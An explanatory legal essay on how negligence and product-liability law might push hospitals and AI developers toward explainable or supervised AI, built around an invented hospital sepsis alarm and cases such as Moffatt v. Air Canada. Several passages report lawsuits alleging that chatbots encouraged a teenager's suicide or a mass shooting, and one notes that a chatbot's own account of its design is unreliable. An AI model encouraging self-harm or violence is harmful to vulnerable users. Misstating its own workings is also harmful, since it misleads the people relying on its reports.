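# Tort liability as a driver of explainability and oversight in deployed AI

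## How could the threat of being sued make a company explain or supervise its AI?

Tort law makes people and companies pay for harm they wrongfully cause. A surgeon who amputates the wrong leg can be sued, and so can a driver who kills someone while looking at a phone. Hospitals, lenders, insurers and carmakers now leave part of their work to AI, often using systems whose inner workings nobody can read. In *Untangling AI Liability*, the tort scholars Abraham and Sharkey describe this "black-box" problem as an inability to look inside an AI system and identify what it did, and how, in a given instance.

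The threat of being sued might lead a company to choose AI that people can understand, or to have people check it. The company has a reason to prevent injuries if it expects to pay for them, and a reason to know how it reached a decision if it may have to defend that decision in court. But many things have to go right between an injury and the company's next AI purchase for liability to have this effect.

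### What an injured person has to prove

The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a primer for members of the US Congress, lists three purposes of tort law: to compensate the injured, to deter harmful conduct and to punish it. In the United States, most tort law is state law, and judges developed much of it case by case. Each European Union member state has its own liability law, alongside some rules common to all of them.

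Regulation usually sets public standards in advance, and an agency can enforce them before anyone gets hurt. In tort, the injured person sues after the harm. Tort also differs from contract, which binds the people who made an agreement. A company owes a duty of care to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk, as an article in Lawfare explains, so a patient who never signed anything with a software developer may still be able to sue the developer.

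The most general tort is negligence, meaning harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The claimant ordinarily has to prove four things:

- **Duty.** The defendant owed the claimant care. Doctors owe their patients the care that prevails in their profession.
- **Breach.** The defendant fell short of that care.
- **Causation.** The injury would not have happened without the breach, and the connection between the two is reasonably direct.
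- **Damage.** The claimant suffered a harm that the law recognises. Courts readily accept bodily injury and are more reluctant about purely financial loss, which is one reason why a rejected loan applicant usually looks to statutes that require lenders to give reasons.

In US civil cases the claimant must show that the claim is more likely true than not, which means a probability above 50 percent, according to another Lawfare article. An employer is generally liable for its employees' carelessness at work.

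Product liability is a form of strict liability, so a commercial seller can owe damages for a defective product no matter how careful it was. US courts disagree about when software counts as a product. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) notes that the EU's new product liability directive covers software and AI, and that member states have until December 2026 to write it into national law.

### A hospital with two sepsis tools

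Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and delayed treatment can kill. In this invented example, a hospital sees 200 patients with sepsis a year and wants software to warn its staff early.

One developer offers an opaque alarm, a large machine-learning model that calculates a risk score from the patient's whole record. In tests, it catches 180 of the 200 cases in time. The alternative is a scorecard that catches 170. It adds up points for a fast pulse, low blood pressure, confusion and a few other signs, and triggers a call to a doctor at six points. The scorecard is an interpretable model because a nurse can see how the inputs produce the output, such as exactly which four signs gave a patient a score of seven.

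The alarm's developer might offer a post-hoc explanation. A separate program would study the alarm's behaviour and print a list of reasons beside each score, such as "rising pulse, abnormal blood test". The list may or may not match what the alarm computed.

*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017), written by a working group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, argues that a legally useful explanation has to answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors in a decision were, whether changing one factor would have changed the outcome, and why two similar cases came out differently. Answering these questions doesn't require describing the model's internal workings. With a patient-monitoring alarm, for instance, an examiner can change the pulse reading slightly and check whether the explanation still predicts what the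 alarm does. Repeating the test over many patients shows how often the explanation is faithful and where it fails.

Later writers are more cautious about how well explanation methods work. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, reviews research in which different methods disagreed about the same model and data scientists had no reliable way to choose between them. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) says that reading the reasoning a language model writes out before answering can help, but that such methods often fail to capture the real reasons for an output.

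Supervision also comes in two kinds. One is human review, as when a nurse looks at each alert and can override it. The other is system monitoring, as when a quality committee counts missed cases across the hospital every month. The committee can discover that the alarm fails more often for women, a pattern no single case would reveal. But a lawsuit is normally about one patient, and as Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out, figures on overall performance cannot determine blame for a single decision.

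### Asking of AI what the law asks of people

The 2017 working group also recommended that the law require an explanation for an AI system's decision wherever it would require one from a person making the same decision. Later debate often returns to this recommendation. A weaker requirement would let decision-makers avoid explaining themselves by using software. Requiring explanations in more cases would make developers pay for explanations that nobody legally needs, and might push them towards simple models that perform worse.

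The standard is less demanding than it may look, because US law often doesn't require people to give reasons. A jury doesn't have to explain why it believed a witness, for example, though a judge must explain a criminal sentence. Under strict liability, the defendant's reasons don't affect whether it owes damages.

A doctor who wrote nothing down can still say a year later what she was thinking, but an AI system that stored nothing about a decision leaves nothing to examine. Developers therefore have to provide for explanation when they design the system, before anyone knows there will be an injury. The group advised them to keep enough data from each decision to reconstruct it.

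O'Shaughnessy, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, lists liability as one of five ways policymakers have used explainability. The other four are specific duties to give reasons (as in US credit law), non-binding guidance on how banks manage their models, governance rules for heavily regulated industries such as insurance, and broad duties to open a system to public inspection. Liability is the least direct of the five because no one orders the company to explain anything. O'Shaughnessy's example was a proposed EU directive that would have made it easier for claimants to get evidence about AI and prove causation. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025, according to the website AI Standard of Care.

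### From an injury to a changed decision

Suppose the hospital buys the opaque alarm. One night it fails to go off, treatment starts six hours late, and the patient loses a leg. For tort law to affect the hospital's next choice of software, the family must notice that something went wrong, sue, obtain evidence, and win or settle on good terms. The hospital must also anticipate such costs and change how it uses AI to avoid them.

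A missed alarm may go unnoticed because sepsis can worsen quickly without any software error, and nothing at the bedside shows that an alarm should have sounded. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (Mansi, Karusala and Riedl, 2025) describes a similar case in which housing applicants may never learn that an algorithm violated their rights. With the scorecard, a second doctor can add up the points in the chart and see that the patient had seven at midnight.

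A family that does suspect the alarm then needs a lawyer willing to take the case. Analysing a complex model requires expensive experts, and O'Shaughnessy warns that the expense may rule out all but the best-funded or most obvious claims. Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the added cost and uncertainty also affect claimants who would probably find proof eventually, reducing the settlement they can expect and perhaps deterring them from suing.

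Court-ordered disclosure of evidence does not help much if the hospital kept no record of what the alarm computed that night. Courts have some remedies for missing records, such as drawing an inference against the party that should have kept them. Even good records may not help a lawyer who cannot interpret them. Mansi and colleagues cite a study of US public defenders who tried to challenge forensic software. The defenders had the software's performance evaluations but still struggled to build a case, partly because they could not work out how the tools had been developed and used.

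The family must then prove breach and causation. To show breach, they might call an expert to testify that a careful hospital would have demanded an explanation with every score. O'Shaughnessy doubts that this would work, because the field has no settled practice for the hospital to have departed from. An explanation of an opaque model is usually too approximate to settle causation. But causation also depends on whether treatment six hours earlier would have saved the leg, a purely medical question that is just as hard to answer with a scorecard.

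Some scholars think opacity hinders lawsuits less than this suggests. Lior's *Holding AI Accountable* (2024) argues that AI, even when it is a black box, has yet to displace traditional doctrines such as foreseeability and employers' liability for their employees. Ramakrishnan expects that when a chatbot encourages a teenager to kill himself, the family will probably find enough evidence of carelessness to reach a jury, since behaviour that bad suggests a careless developer. That argument is strongest when the output is plainly outrageous. It is weaker when a warning tool misses a case of sepsis, because every such tool misses some patients, so one miss is weak evidence of carelessness.

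### What the hospital expects to pay

The economists Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Punishing Robots*, put the company's calculation into a short formula. The expected profit from a technology is

*b* − *rH*

where *b* is the profit before any liability, *r* is the probability that the technology injures someone, and *H* is what the company expects an injury to cost it, taking into account how likely a suit is. *H* stays above zero even for a fully insured company, because lawsuits consume staff time and damage reputations. If *H* rises, riskier technologies lose more of their appeal than safer ones do, so liability can change which technologies a company invests in. The effect is weakest where the new technology is so profitable that the company would adopt it anyway.

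Galasso and Luo use the same *H* for the old and new technologies, but opacity can make *H* differ between tools. The table shows this for the invented hospital, assuming that half of all missed patients suffer serious harm that a timely warning would have prevented.

| | Opaque alarm | Scorecard |
|---|---|---|
| Patients missed per year | 20 | 30 |
| Patients seriously harmed | 10 | 15 |
| Chance that the family suspects the tool | 20% | 40% |
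| Chance that a suspicious family sues | 25% | 50% |
| Chance that the suit succeeds | 20% | 50% |
| Cost of a successful suit | $1 million | $1 million |
| Expected cost per harmed patient (*H*) | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected cost per year | $100,000 | $1.5 million |

The alarm costs the hospital less partly because it is safer, but most of the difference comes from the middle rows. Even if the alarm harmed 30 patients a year, twice as many as the scorecard, the hospital would expect to pay only $300,000. Easier proof would narrow the gap without closing it. If families who suspected the alarm sued and won as often as families who suspected the scorecard, the alarm's original bill would rise to $500,000, a third of the scorecard's, in part because families would still notice only half as often.

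The odds could also favor a hospital that can explain its AI. A jury might resent a hospital that cannot say why its alarm stayed silent, and Ramakrishnan cites empirical work that found that reputational harm from litigation deters companies more than the financial cost does. Hospitals have little experience to guide them. US suits over health-related AI were generally at an early stage in August 2026 and had produced no findings on the merits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026).

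### Five ways to respond

A hospital that expects to pay can respond in at least five ways, but only two of them could help people understand or supervise its AI better.

Buying the scorecard lets staff check each warning, but it also lets the family's lawyer do so, and in the example it means ten more missed patients a year. Doshi-Velez and colleagues worried about this trade, in which someone gives up the better decision for one that is easier to defend in court.

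The hospital can keep the alarm and add human review by requiring a doctor to assess the patients the alarm passes over as well as those it flags. This protects patients if the doctor has the time and information to disagree with the software, but it also gives the hospital somebody to blame. *Explainability matters* (Wei, Verona and colleagues, 2025) contrasts an unexplained "Oracle" with an "AI Colleague" that gives reasons, and examines how the degree of explainability and automation can affect how liability is divided between the medical side and the manufacturer.

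A third response is defensive documentation, in which the hospital makes, words or withholds records mainly to limit its liability. Test results can prove that a company was diligent, but they can also prove that it knew about a danger, which exposes it to punitive damages on top of compensation. Ramakrishnan concludes that the prospect of suits can discourage AI developers from investigating risks. Mansi and colleagues report that fear of malpractice suits already leads physicians to order more tests and refer more patients elsewhere, which raises costs without apparently improving care.

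The hospital can also leave the alarm unchanged and pass the risk on through a contract that makes the developer pay or an insurance policy that spreads the loss.

A company can also respond to the threat of being sued by doing without AI. The economic model in *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) shows that this avoidance does not necessarily rise steadily with liability. Depending on how strongly liability affects the AI's design, doctors in the model may use AI too much when liability is low, too little when it is intermediate, and too much again when it is high. Withdrawal can be extensive, as an older case from medical implants shows. After the jaw-implant maker Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a raw material. DuPont won every case, but the litigation took ten years and cost over $40 million, while its revenue from the implants was a few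 thousand dollars. Galasso and Luo report that many suppliers left the market for permanent implants and that patenting of new implants fell substantially.

A hospital or developer may change its AI for reasons unrelated to tort law. Epic, the largest US supplier of electronic health records, deployed a sepsis prediction model that drew heavy criticism for poor performance. According to Mansi and colleagues, Epic eventually withdrew the model because it disrupted patient care so much, and no lawsuit was involved.

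## When is it negligent to rely on a model nobody can explain?

A hospital is not negligent merely because its sepsis alarm missed a patient. To prove breach, the patient's family has to show that someone was careless. That could be the hospital, which chose an opaque alarm months earlier, or the doctor, who relied on the alarm that night when it did not sound. Much of the legal argument about opaque AI concerns which of these decisions a court should examine and what a careful person would have done differently.

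### Putting a price on care

Lawyers often explain breach with a formula that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose and sank. A precaution is due when

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it, and *L* is the size of the harm. Few precautions remove a risk completely, so in practice *B* has to be lower than the value of the harm that the precaution would prevent. Juries seldom do this arithmetic, but it makes the trade-off easy to see.

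In the sepsis example, the precaution is to replace the opaque alarm with the scorecard. Suppose the alarm still misses 10 of every 100 patients with sepsis, and doctors catch none of those misses because, when it stays silent, they see no reasoning to check. An improved scorecard misses 13, but doctors can see how it reached each total and may notice, for example, that a patient scored low only because her heart medication was keeping her pulse slow. If doctors catch 5 of the 13 misses this way, 8 remain, which is fewer than with the alarm, but if they catch only 2, 11 remain.

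The table keeps the earlier assumption that half of all missed patients suffer serious harm, and values each such harm at $1 million.

| Per 100 patients with sepsis | Opaque alarm | Scorecard, doctors catch 5 | Scorecard, doctors catch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by the tool | 10 | 13 | 13 |
| Caught by doctors | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Still missed | 10 | 8 | 11 |
| Seriously harmed | 5 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Value of the harm | $5 million | $4 million | $5.5 million |

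The hospital sees 200 such patients a year. If doctors catch 5 misses in every 100 patients, switching to the scorecard prevents $2 million of harm a year, and keeping the alarm is negligent if the switch would cost less than that. If doctors catch only 2, switching adds $1 million of harm a year, and the opaque alarm is the careful choice even if the scorecard is free. The two tools tie when doctors catch 3. Somebody has to test the doctors and the software together to find out which case the hospital is in, because the software's accuracy alone isn't enough to tell. A fuller calculation would also count false alarms.

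The formula includes the patient's whole loss, but the hospital's expected bill is much smaller because most families never sue. A hospital can therefore save money by falling short of the standard of care.

### When a doctor may use a model, and when she must

In *Explainable AI under contract and tort law*, Hacker, Krestel and colleagues (2020) apply similar reasoning to medical diagnosis, drawing mainly on German and US law. They distinguish whether a doctor may use a model without being negligent from whether she is negligent if she doesn't use it.

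They begin from the rule that hospitals need not buy the best equipment on the market. Existing methods are good enough while they remain within the state of the art. But the minimum rises as better methods appear, and at some point it could rise far enough to require AI. They propose three conditions for such a duty:

1. Using the model must not itself be negligent. The model has to perform significantly better than doctors working without it, in several independent studies and in real clinics. If the model is opaque, its extra accuracy must also outweigh the risks of not seeing its reasons.
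2. The model must fit smoothly into medical work, which generally means that doctors understand its advice well enough to question it.
3. The cost must be reasonable given the provider's revenue. A small practice that can't afford the model would have to refer patients to one that has it.

A model that meets the first condition is lawful to use. Failing to use it is negligent only when it meets all three. Explainability is therefore usually a condition of the duty to use a model, but not of lawful use. They argue that a doctor who disagrees with an opaque model often cannot tell whether it is wrong or has detected something she missed. She can't challenge its reasoning, so the law should not normally oblige her to use it.

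Lawful use still depends partly on explainability, because the first condition involves a weighing much like the one in the table. Hacker and colleagues say that a doctor must choose the explainable model when two models perform equally well. She should choose the opaque model when it is more accurate and doctors could spot its errors from general medical knowledge. But the standard of care requires the explainable model when doctors need an explanation to spot dangerous errors, or would spot them far more easily with one. They think this last situation will be common, so their argument would rule out many opaque tools in practice.

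The expectation that reasons will help doctors catch errors is the weakest part of the case. In the invented hospital, the answer depends entirely on the difference between catching 5 errors and catching 2. Whether reasons make such a difference is an empirical question, and the paper's experiment did not test it. The experiment measured how accurately different models sorted spam.

Hacker and colleagues also allow an exception for opaque models that are nearly perfect at a task. If a model found more than 95 percent of true cases in actual use, for example, doctors would have less need to question its results, and they might have a duty to use it. The hospital would need a procedure for when doctors disagreed with the model, such as sending the case to a panel of specialists. The hypothetical alarm, which finds 90 percent, would not qualify. Hacker and colleagues thought in 2020 that such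 models were a long way off in clinical practice, but the exception matters more as models improve.

A doctor who is required to use a model must still use her own judgement. If she has sound professional reasons to think the model is wrong, she must override it, and she is not liable if the model turns out to have been right. If she follows the model and it is wrong, she is negligent only if a competent professional would have seen the reasons to depart from it. One such reason might be that the patient is unlike anyone in the training data. Under these rules, blindly following the software is not the safest course for a doctor who fears a lawsuit.

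The paper extends the argument to managers who use AI to value a company before a takeover. Courts give managers wide discretion over business decisions if they informed themselves properly first. Several bodies within a company have to examine a merger, and they can't do so if nobody can explain the valuation.

These are doctrinal arguments, not court holdings. Hacker and colleagues knew of no court that had yet considered whether a doctor might have to adopt such a model to avoid liability.

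### Errors that no careful user could catch

Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, doubts that negligence law will work well for people injured by AI tools. A person breaches the duty of care only if more care would have prevented the harm. Selbst argues that with much of today's AI, no amount of care by the user would have prevented it.

The argument depends on what the AI is for. Some systems copy human abilities. A car's vision system detects dogs, buses and crosswalks, and anyone watching can tell when it misses one. Other systems are valuable because they find patterns that people cannot. A doctor who could reliably second-guess such a tool would have little use for it. When it reports a rare disease that she had not suspected, she has no principled way to decide whether to believe it, and there is often no proof that it was wrong until the patient is injured.

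This makes fault depend on the decision to adopt the tool. If that decision was reasonable, a court cannot later blame the doctor for missing errors that no human could detect, because that would impose strict liability. Selbst concludes that AI may reduce the total number of injuries while leaving the people it does injure without a claim. In the invented hospital, if doctors would catch only 2 of the scorecard's misses, buying the opaque alarm is the careful choice. But the alarm still misses 10 patients in every 100, and none of them can show that the hospital or the doctor was careless.

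An explanation helps a user catch a model's error only if the user knows enough to judge the explanation. Selbst describes a model of pneumonia risk, built so that people could read it, which had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern in the data was real, probably because patients with asthma sought help sooner and got emergency treatment. But a doctor who saw the model rate an asthmatic patient as low risk would know to overrule it, and might be negligent if she didn't. If the model had linked pneumonia to skin cancer instead, she would not have known whether the link was a mistake.

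Experience may also help. Selbst cites a study of a sepsis tool at Duke University's hospitals, where staff developed new intuitions about the software as they used it. Courts could build such knowledge into the standard of care, as they have with earlier technologies. Selbst expects corporate secrecy, the speed of AI development and the differences between settings to slow this process. He suggests that legislatures may need to at least require AI to be interpretable and transparent. He also raises problems that explanation would not solve, including security flaws and people's limited attention.

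Selbst and Hacker et al. reach different conclusions, but both think that reasons can expose errors and that choosing a tool can be negligent. They differ mainly over how often reasons will expose the errors that matter. If they often do, a family can argue that the hospital should have bought the scorecard, and an expert could even apply it to the old chart to show that it would have flagged this patient. The family has little left to argue if reasons rarely expose those errors.

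Selbst's analysis also implies that a doctor who thinks only about her own liability may prefer the opaque alarm to the scorecard, unless courts also examine the hospital's reasons for buying the alarm. She can be at fault for overlooking a visible error in the scorecard, but the alarm gives her no visible error to overlook.

### Judging the people who build the model

A court can also examine the developer's choices, even if nobody can explain the model. Choi takes this approach in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), objecting that most AI policy focuses on the technology and lets engineers distance themselves from the harm it causes. In a negligence suit, the court would ask whether the engineers were careful in designing, testing, deploying and maintaining the system.

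For the sepsis alarm, a lawyer could ask whether the developer trained it on patients like this hospital's, whether it measured missed cases separately for men and women, and what it did when customers reported failures. Engineers can answer these questions even if nobody can say why the alarm stayed silent on a given night. According to *AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024), developers exercise most of their discretion in the early stages of the work, such as when they choose the learning algorithm, its initial settings and parts of the training data. Scrutiny of this work gives the developer a reason to test carefully and keep records of the tests, but no particular reason to build a model that doctors can understand.

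Choi's *AI Malpractice* favours strict liability over negligence for the immediate future, partly because society doesn't yet depend on AI services as it depends on medicine or ordinary software. Courts would move to a negligence standard as AI becomes essential. His essay on developers puts more weight on fault, calling it the default starting point for discussing AI accountability.

Sharma (2025) doubts that changing the standard of care would be enough to reform AI development. She thinks developers also need a change of culture and self-governing professional institutions like those of the older professions.

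Ramakrishnan defends negligence liability for foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots and AI agents. One such model may write code, advise patients and negotiate sales, so rules made for a particular product or activity fit it badly. The duty to take reasonable care is general enough to cover a model that a company uses only internally, gives away or fails to protect from theft. Negligence also lets a court consider a model's benefits to people other than its developer. Stricter liability might lead developers to withhold those benefits.

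Ramakrishnan qualifies his defence because he finds two gaps, one of which concerns purely financial or emotional harm. If a carelessly built AI sales agent defrauds a customer, the customer may have no claim against the developer under existing negligence law, because developers usually have no duty to prevent that kind of loss. He would extend the duty to cover AI behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it.

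The other gap is the cost of proving breach. Ramakrishnan proposes a "behavioral malfunction" doctrine, under which a claimant who shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. A stronger version would make the developer prove that it had been careful. Either would help the family of a child whom a chatbot encouraged to commit suicide, because they would not have to find out how the model produced its replies. The sepsis family would gain less, because one missed case is hard to call a malfunction.

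Ramakrishnan and Selbst therefore disagree less than they seem to, because Ramakrishnan is thinking mainly of developers and behaviour anyone can recognise as wrong, while Selbst is thinking of users and errors that look just like good advice.

### What other professionals do, and what statutes require

US courts do not decide every case by the Hand formula. They ordinarily ask what a reasonable person should have done, but they usually judge doctors by customary care, what members of the profession actually do. Choi explains that when a profession has several schools of thought, a doctor who follows a minority school can still meet the standard.

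This difference could decide whether relying on an opaque alarm is negligent. If most hospitals use opaque alarms, a doctor who follows that custom has a strong defence, even where the scorecard does better in the table. That defence would last until enough hospitals changed their practice for other reasons. Hacker and colleagues give custom less weight. They argue that empirical evidence increasingly shapes the medical standard, and that even clinical guidelines do not settle whether a doctor was negligent.

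It is unclear whether software developers count as professionals in this sense. Under the ordinary standard, as Choi notes, following industry practice is no defence if the whole industry takes too little care. A developer could not excuse an opaque alarm by showing that all its competitors sell opaque alarms too. But a court would not expect the developer to adopt a new explanation method as soon as it appears in the research literature.

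Industry standards could eventually make the expectation more precise. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, write that courts generally treat a failure to follow safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. But there are few such standards for explainability so far. Choi points out that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework lists explainability among its principles but leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to human judgement.

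A statute can settle the matter more firmly. If a defendant breaks a law meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, courts often treat the violation as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. Lawyers call the conclusive version negligence per se. Suppose a state required a clinician to review every patient a sepsis alarm did not flag. A hospital that skipped the review could hardly argue that doing so was reasonable, though the family would still have to prove that a review would have saved the leg. Obeying the statute would not guarantee protection from suit. Courts usually treat compliance as necessary but not sufficient, as van der Merwe and colleagues explain. The interpretability requirement that Selbst suggests could work the same way, replacing a dispute over reasonable care with the question of whether the company obeyed the law.

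### What courts have decided so far

The best-known ruling against a company that deployed a chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small-claims case decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's website chatbot told Moffatt that passengers could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. A page the chatbot linked to said the opposite. Moffatt bought two flights, applied within a week of the first purchase, and never got the refund, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

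The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, a tort that covers financial loss from careless statements. Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for everything on its website. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

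The tribunal didn't need an explanation of how Air Canada's chatbot worked, because it could see that the chatbot's answer was wrong by comparing it with the airline's own policy. Air Canada gave no information about what kind of system it was, and *A Word of Caution*, by the law firm McMillan, notes that it isn't clear whether the chatbot used AI at all. In Selbst's terms this is the easy kind of case, because any employee who checked the answer would have caught the error. When a model misses a case of sepsis, there is no such policy page to check. The ruling also doesn't bind courts in the United States or the European Union.

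US cases have mostly ended or paused before anyone decided whether the defendant was careless. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the death of her son, who had used a chatbot. A federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the case in 2025. Ramakrishnan treats that refusal as early evidence that families like hers can reach a jury, but by January 2026 the companies had agreed to settle.

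In July 2026, a Delaware judge avoided several new questions when ruling on a motion to dismiss a suit against Google by a man named Starbuck over its AI's output. According to Claims Journal (2026), Starbuck alleged that Google had deliberately built bias against him into its model, and said he had learned this from the chatbot. A chatbot's account of its own design is the least reliable kind of post-hoc explanation, yet it can still appear in a complaint. The ruling did not concern a deployer's negligence.

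Och, of the law firm Hogan Lovells, writes that AI negligence suits focus on how people selected, deployed, monitored and constrained a system. Choi recommends this approach, which claimants can use even if they cannot interpret the model.

The California Legislature has since barred the defence that the tribunal rejected in Air Canada's case. Its bill AB 316 created *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which took effect in January 2026 and prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing in defence that the AI caused it autonomously. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an analysis of the bill, found no example of a defendant who had won with this argument and cited Air Canada's case as one where it had failed. Choi also considers the argument weak, since a developer who releases an unpredictable system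 without proper controls is probably responsible for the result.

The new section therefore changes less than it might appear to. The final text expressly allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, which technology companies and the California Chamber of Commerce had feared it would exclude. Claimants must still prove every element of their case. A Californian hospital can no longer argue that its alarm acted on its own, but it can still argue that no careful person would have foreseen or caught that night's error. Selbst expects that defence to leave injured patients without compensation.

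## Can an opaque AI system be a defective product?

Product liability might help the patients whom Selbst expects to go uncompensated, because they could sue the alarm's developer without proving that it was careless. They would still have to show that the alarm was defective and that the defect injured them. Opacity alone wouldn't be enough, because they would have to connect it to an injury that a safer product would have prevented.

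### Tests for a defect

US courts traditionally distinguish three kinds of defect. Many use definitions from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars.

- **Manufacturing defect.** The item departs from its intended design, as when a hospital's copy of the alarm is corrupted during installation.
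- **Design defect.** Every copy carries a foreseeable danger that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced.
- **Warning defect.** Reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable danger.

Opacity is rarely a manufacturing defect, because every copy of the system has the same opaque design. Claims of defective design or inadequate warnings depend on what was foreseeable and reasonable, so they resemble negligence claims despite the name "strict liability".

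Some states also allow a claimant to prove a design defect by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the parents in *Raine v. OpenAI*, who sued over their teenage son's suicide, make this argument about ChatGPT. The test suits their case because jurors know how they expect a chatbot to treat a suicidal child, but it works poorly for the sepsis alarm because few patients know how many cases an alarm should catch.

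The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) uses a single test, under which a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts look at what the public at large may expect, given the product's purpose, design and foreseeable use, and expectations are especially high for life-sustaining medical devices. A claimant doesn't formally need to show an alternative design, but the existence of a better product does not by itself prove a defect.

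### What would count as a safer design

Under the Restatement's test, the family has to identify an alternative design that would have made the alarm safer overall and prevented or reduced this patient's injury. The design must have been feasible at a reasonable cost when the developer sold the alarm. Law360's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), written from the defence side, lists feasible alternative design, injury and causation among the traditional principles that still limit AI claims.

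The scorecard is the obvious candidate. In the earlier example, it misses 13 of every 100 patients with sepsis and the alarm misses 10, so the scorecard is safer only if doctors catch more than 3 of its misses. No fixed loss of accuracy defeats the claim, since even 5 more misses per 100 patients would be acceptable if doctors catch 8 because they can read the model.

A scorecard that would have saved this patient may still be the worse design. Suppose the alarm missed 10 patients and the scorecard would have flagged 4 of them. Those four patients' families can show that the scorecard would have helped. But if the scorecard misses 13 patients in total, 7 of them are patients the alarm catches, and the developer will answer that the family's design saves four people but loses seven. The family needs evidence that doctors would have caught enough of the scorecard's errors to reverse that result.

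A chatbot may have no interpretable alternative, since a points-based scorecard can't hold a conversation. US courts are also reluctant to accept a different kind of product as an alternative, such as a hardtop in place of a convertible. Claimants therefore have reason to look for safer designs that don't change the model.

| Change to the alarm | How it might prevent an injury | Likely objection |
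|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | A nurse sees that a score fell just short of an alert, or that the patient is unlike those in the training data | The figures are unreliable, or busy staff would ignore them |
| Log | The developer studies past misses and corrects the model | The record comes too late for the patient it describes |
| Handoff to a human | The alarm sends borderline cases to a nurse instead of staying silent | The extra checks take staff away from other patients |

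None of these changes makes the model less accurate, so the family does not have to justify a loss of accuracy, which is the hardest part of arguing for the scorecard. Suppose 6 of the 10 missed patients scored just below the alert level, and a nurse who checked every borderline patient would recognise 4 of them. If this took 300 ten-minute checks, the hospital would use 50 hours of nursing time to prevent about two serious injuries. A jury could easily find that reasonable. The developer would then have a reason to build in the handoff to a nurse, but not to make the model readable.

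Of the three, a log is the weakest alternative design because it prevents an injury only if someone learns from earlier failures in time. It is more useful as evidence after an injury.

### Warnings about error rates

If the developer knew that its alarm missed 10 patients in every 100 and did not disclose this, the family could argue that the missing warning was itself a defect. They would also have to show that a warning would have changed what someone did, which is difficult if the doctor never read the manual or already knew the error rate.

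A warning that the alarm misses one in four patients whose heart medication slows their pulse is more useful to a doctor than a general notice that the software can make mistakes, because she then knows whom to check. A developer that can't interpret its own model has to find such groups by testing, so a duty to warn about foreseeable failures encourages testing more directly than explainability.

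Under the learned intermediary rule, US law generally lets makers of prescription drugs and many medical devices warn the doctor instead of the patient. The rule depends on the doctor being able to weigh the risk for the individual patient. Under the Restatement, the maker must warn patients directly if it has reason to know that health professionals won't be in a position to reduce the risk. An opaque alarm somewhat weakens the case for relying on the doctor, because a doctor who knows only the overall error rate can't tell when the alarm's silence is likely to be wrong. But warning a patient already ill with sepsis would hardly help, so the family's better argument is usually that the alarm's design was defective.

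With a consumer chatbot, no professional stands between the company and the user, and the people at risk may not be users. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* covers a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the shooting.

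A warning doesn't excuse a dangerous design that the maker could reasonably have improved. Under the European Union's directive, too, a maker cannot escape liability just by listing every conceivable side effect. A line under each answer saying that AI can be wrong therefore gives the maker limited protection.

### Is software a product at all?

These tests apply only to products. If a court treats an AI system as a service, the claimant usually has to prove negligence instead. The Restatement defines a product as tangible property sold for use or consumption, or something else, such as electricity, that people distribute and use in a similar way. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas and words as products, and have rejected claims over Dungeons & Dragons books and violent video games.

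The sepsis alarm falls between a machine and a publication because it gives doctors information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who had trusted a mushroom guide needed liver transplants, and a federal appeals court held that the guide's contents were not a product. The court distinguished the guide from aeronautical charts, which pilots use as technical tools, and suggested that software that fails to produce its intended result might also be a product, which helps the family.

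The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida issued the leading chatbot ruling in May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Sewell Setzer, aged 14, had spent months talking to chatbots on the Character.AI app that played characters from *Game of Thrones*. He shot himself moments after one of the chatbots asked him to "come home". His mother sued, with claims including strict product liability, and the company argued that its app was a service.

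The judge found other courts divided. A California court had thought Facebook was more like a service, while a federal court had compared particular features of social media platforms to tangible goods. In a suit by someone hit by a driver whom Lyft's app had allegedly distracted, a Florida state court had held that the app was a product.

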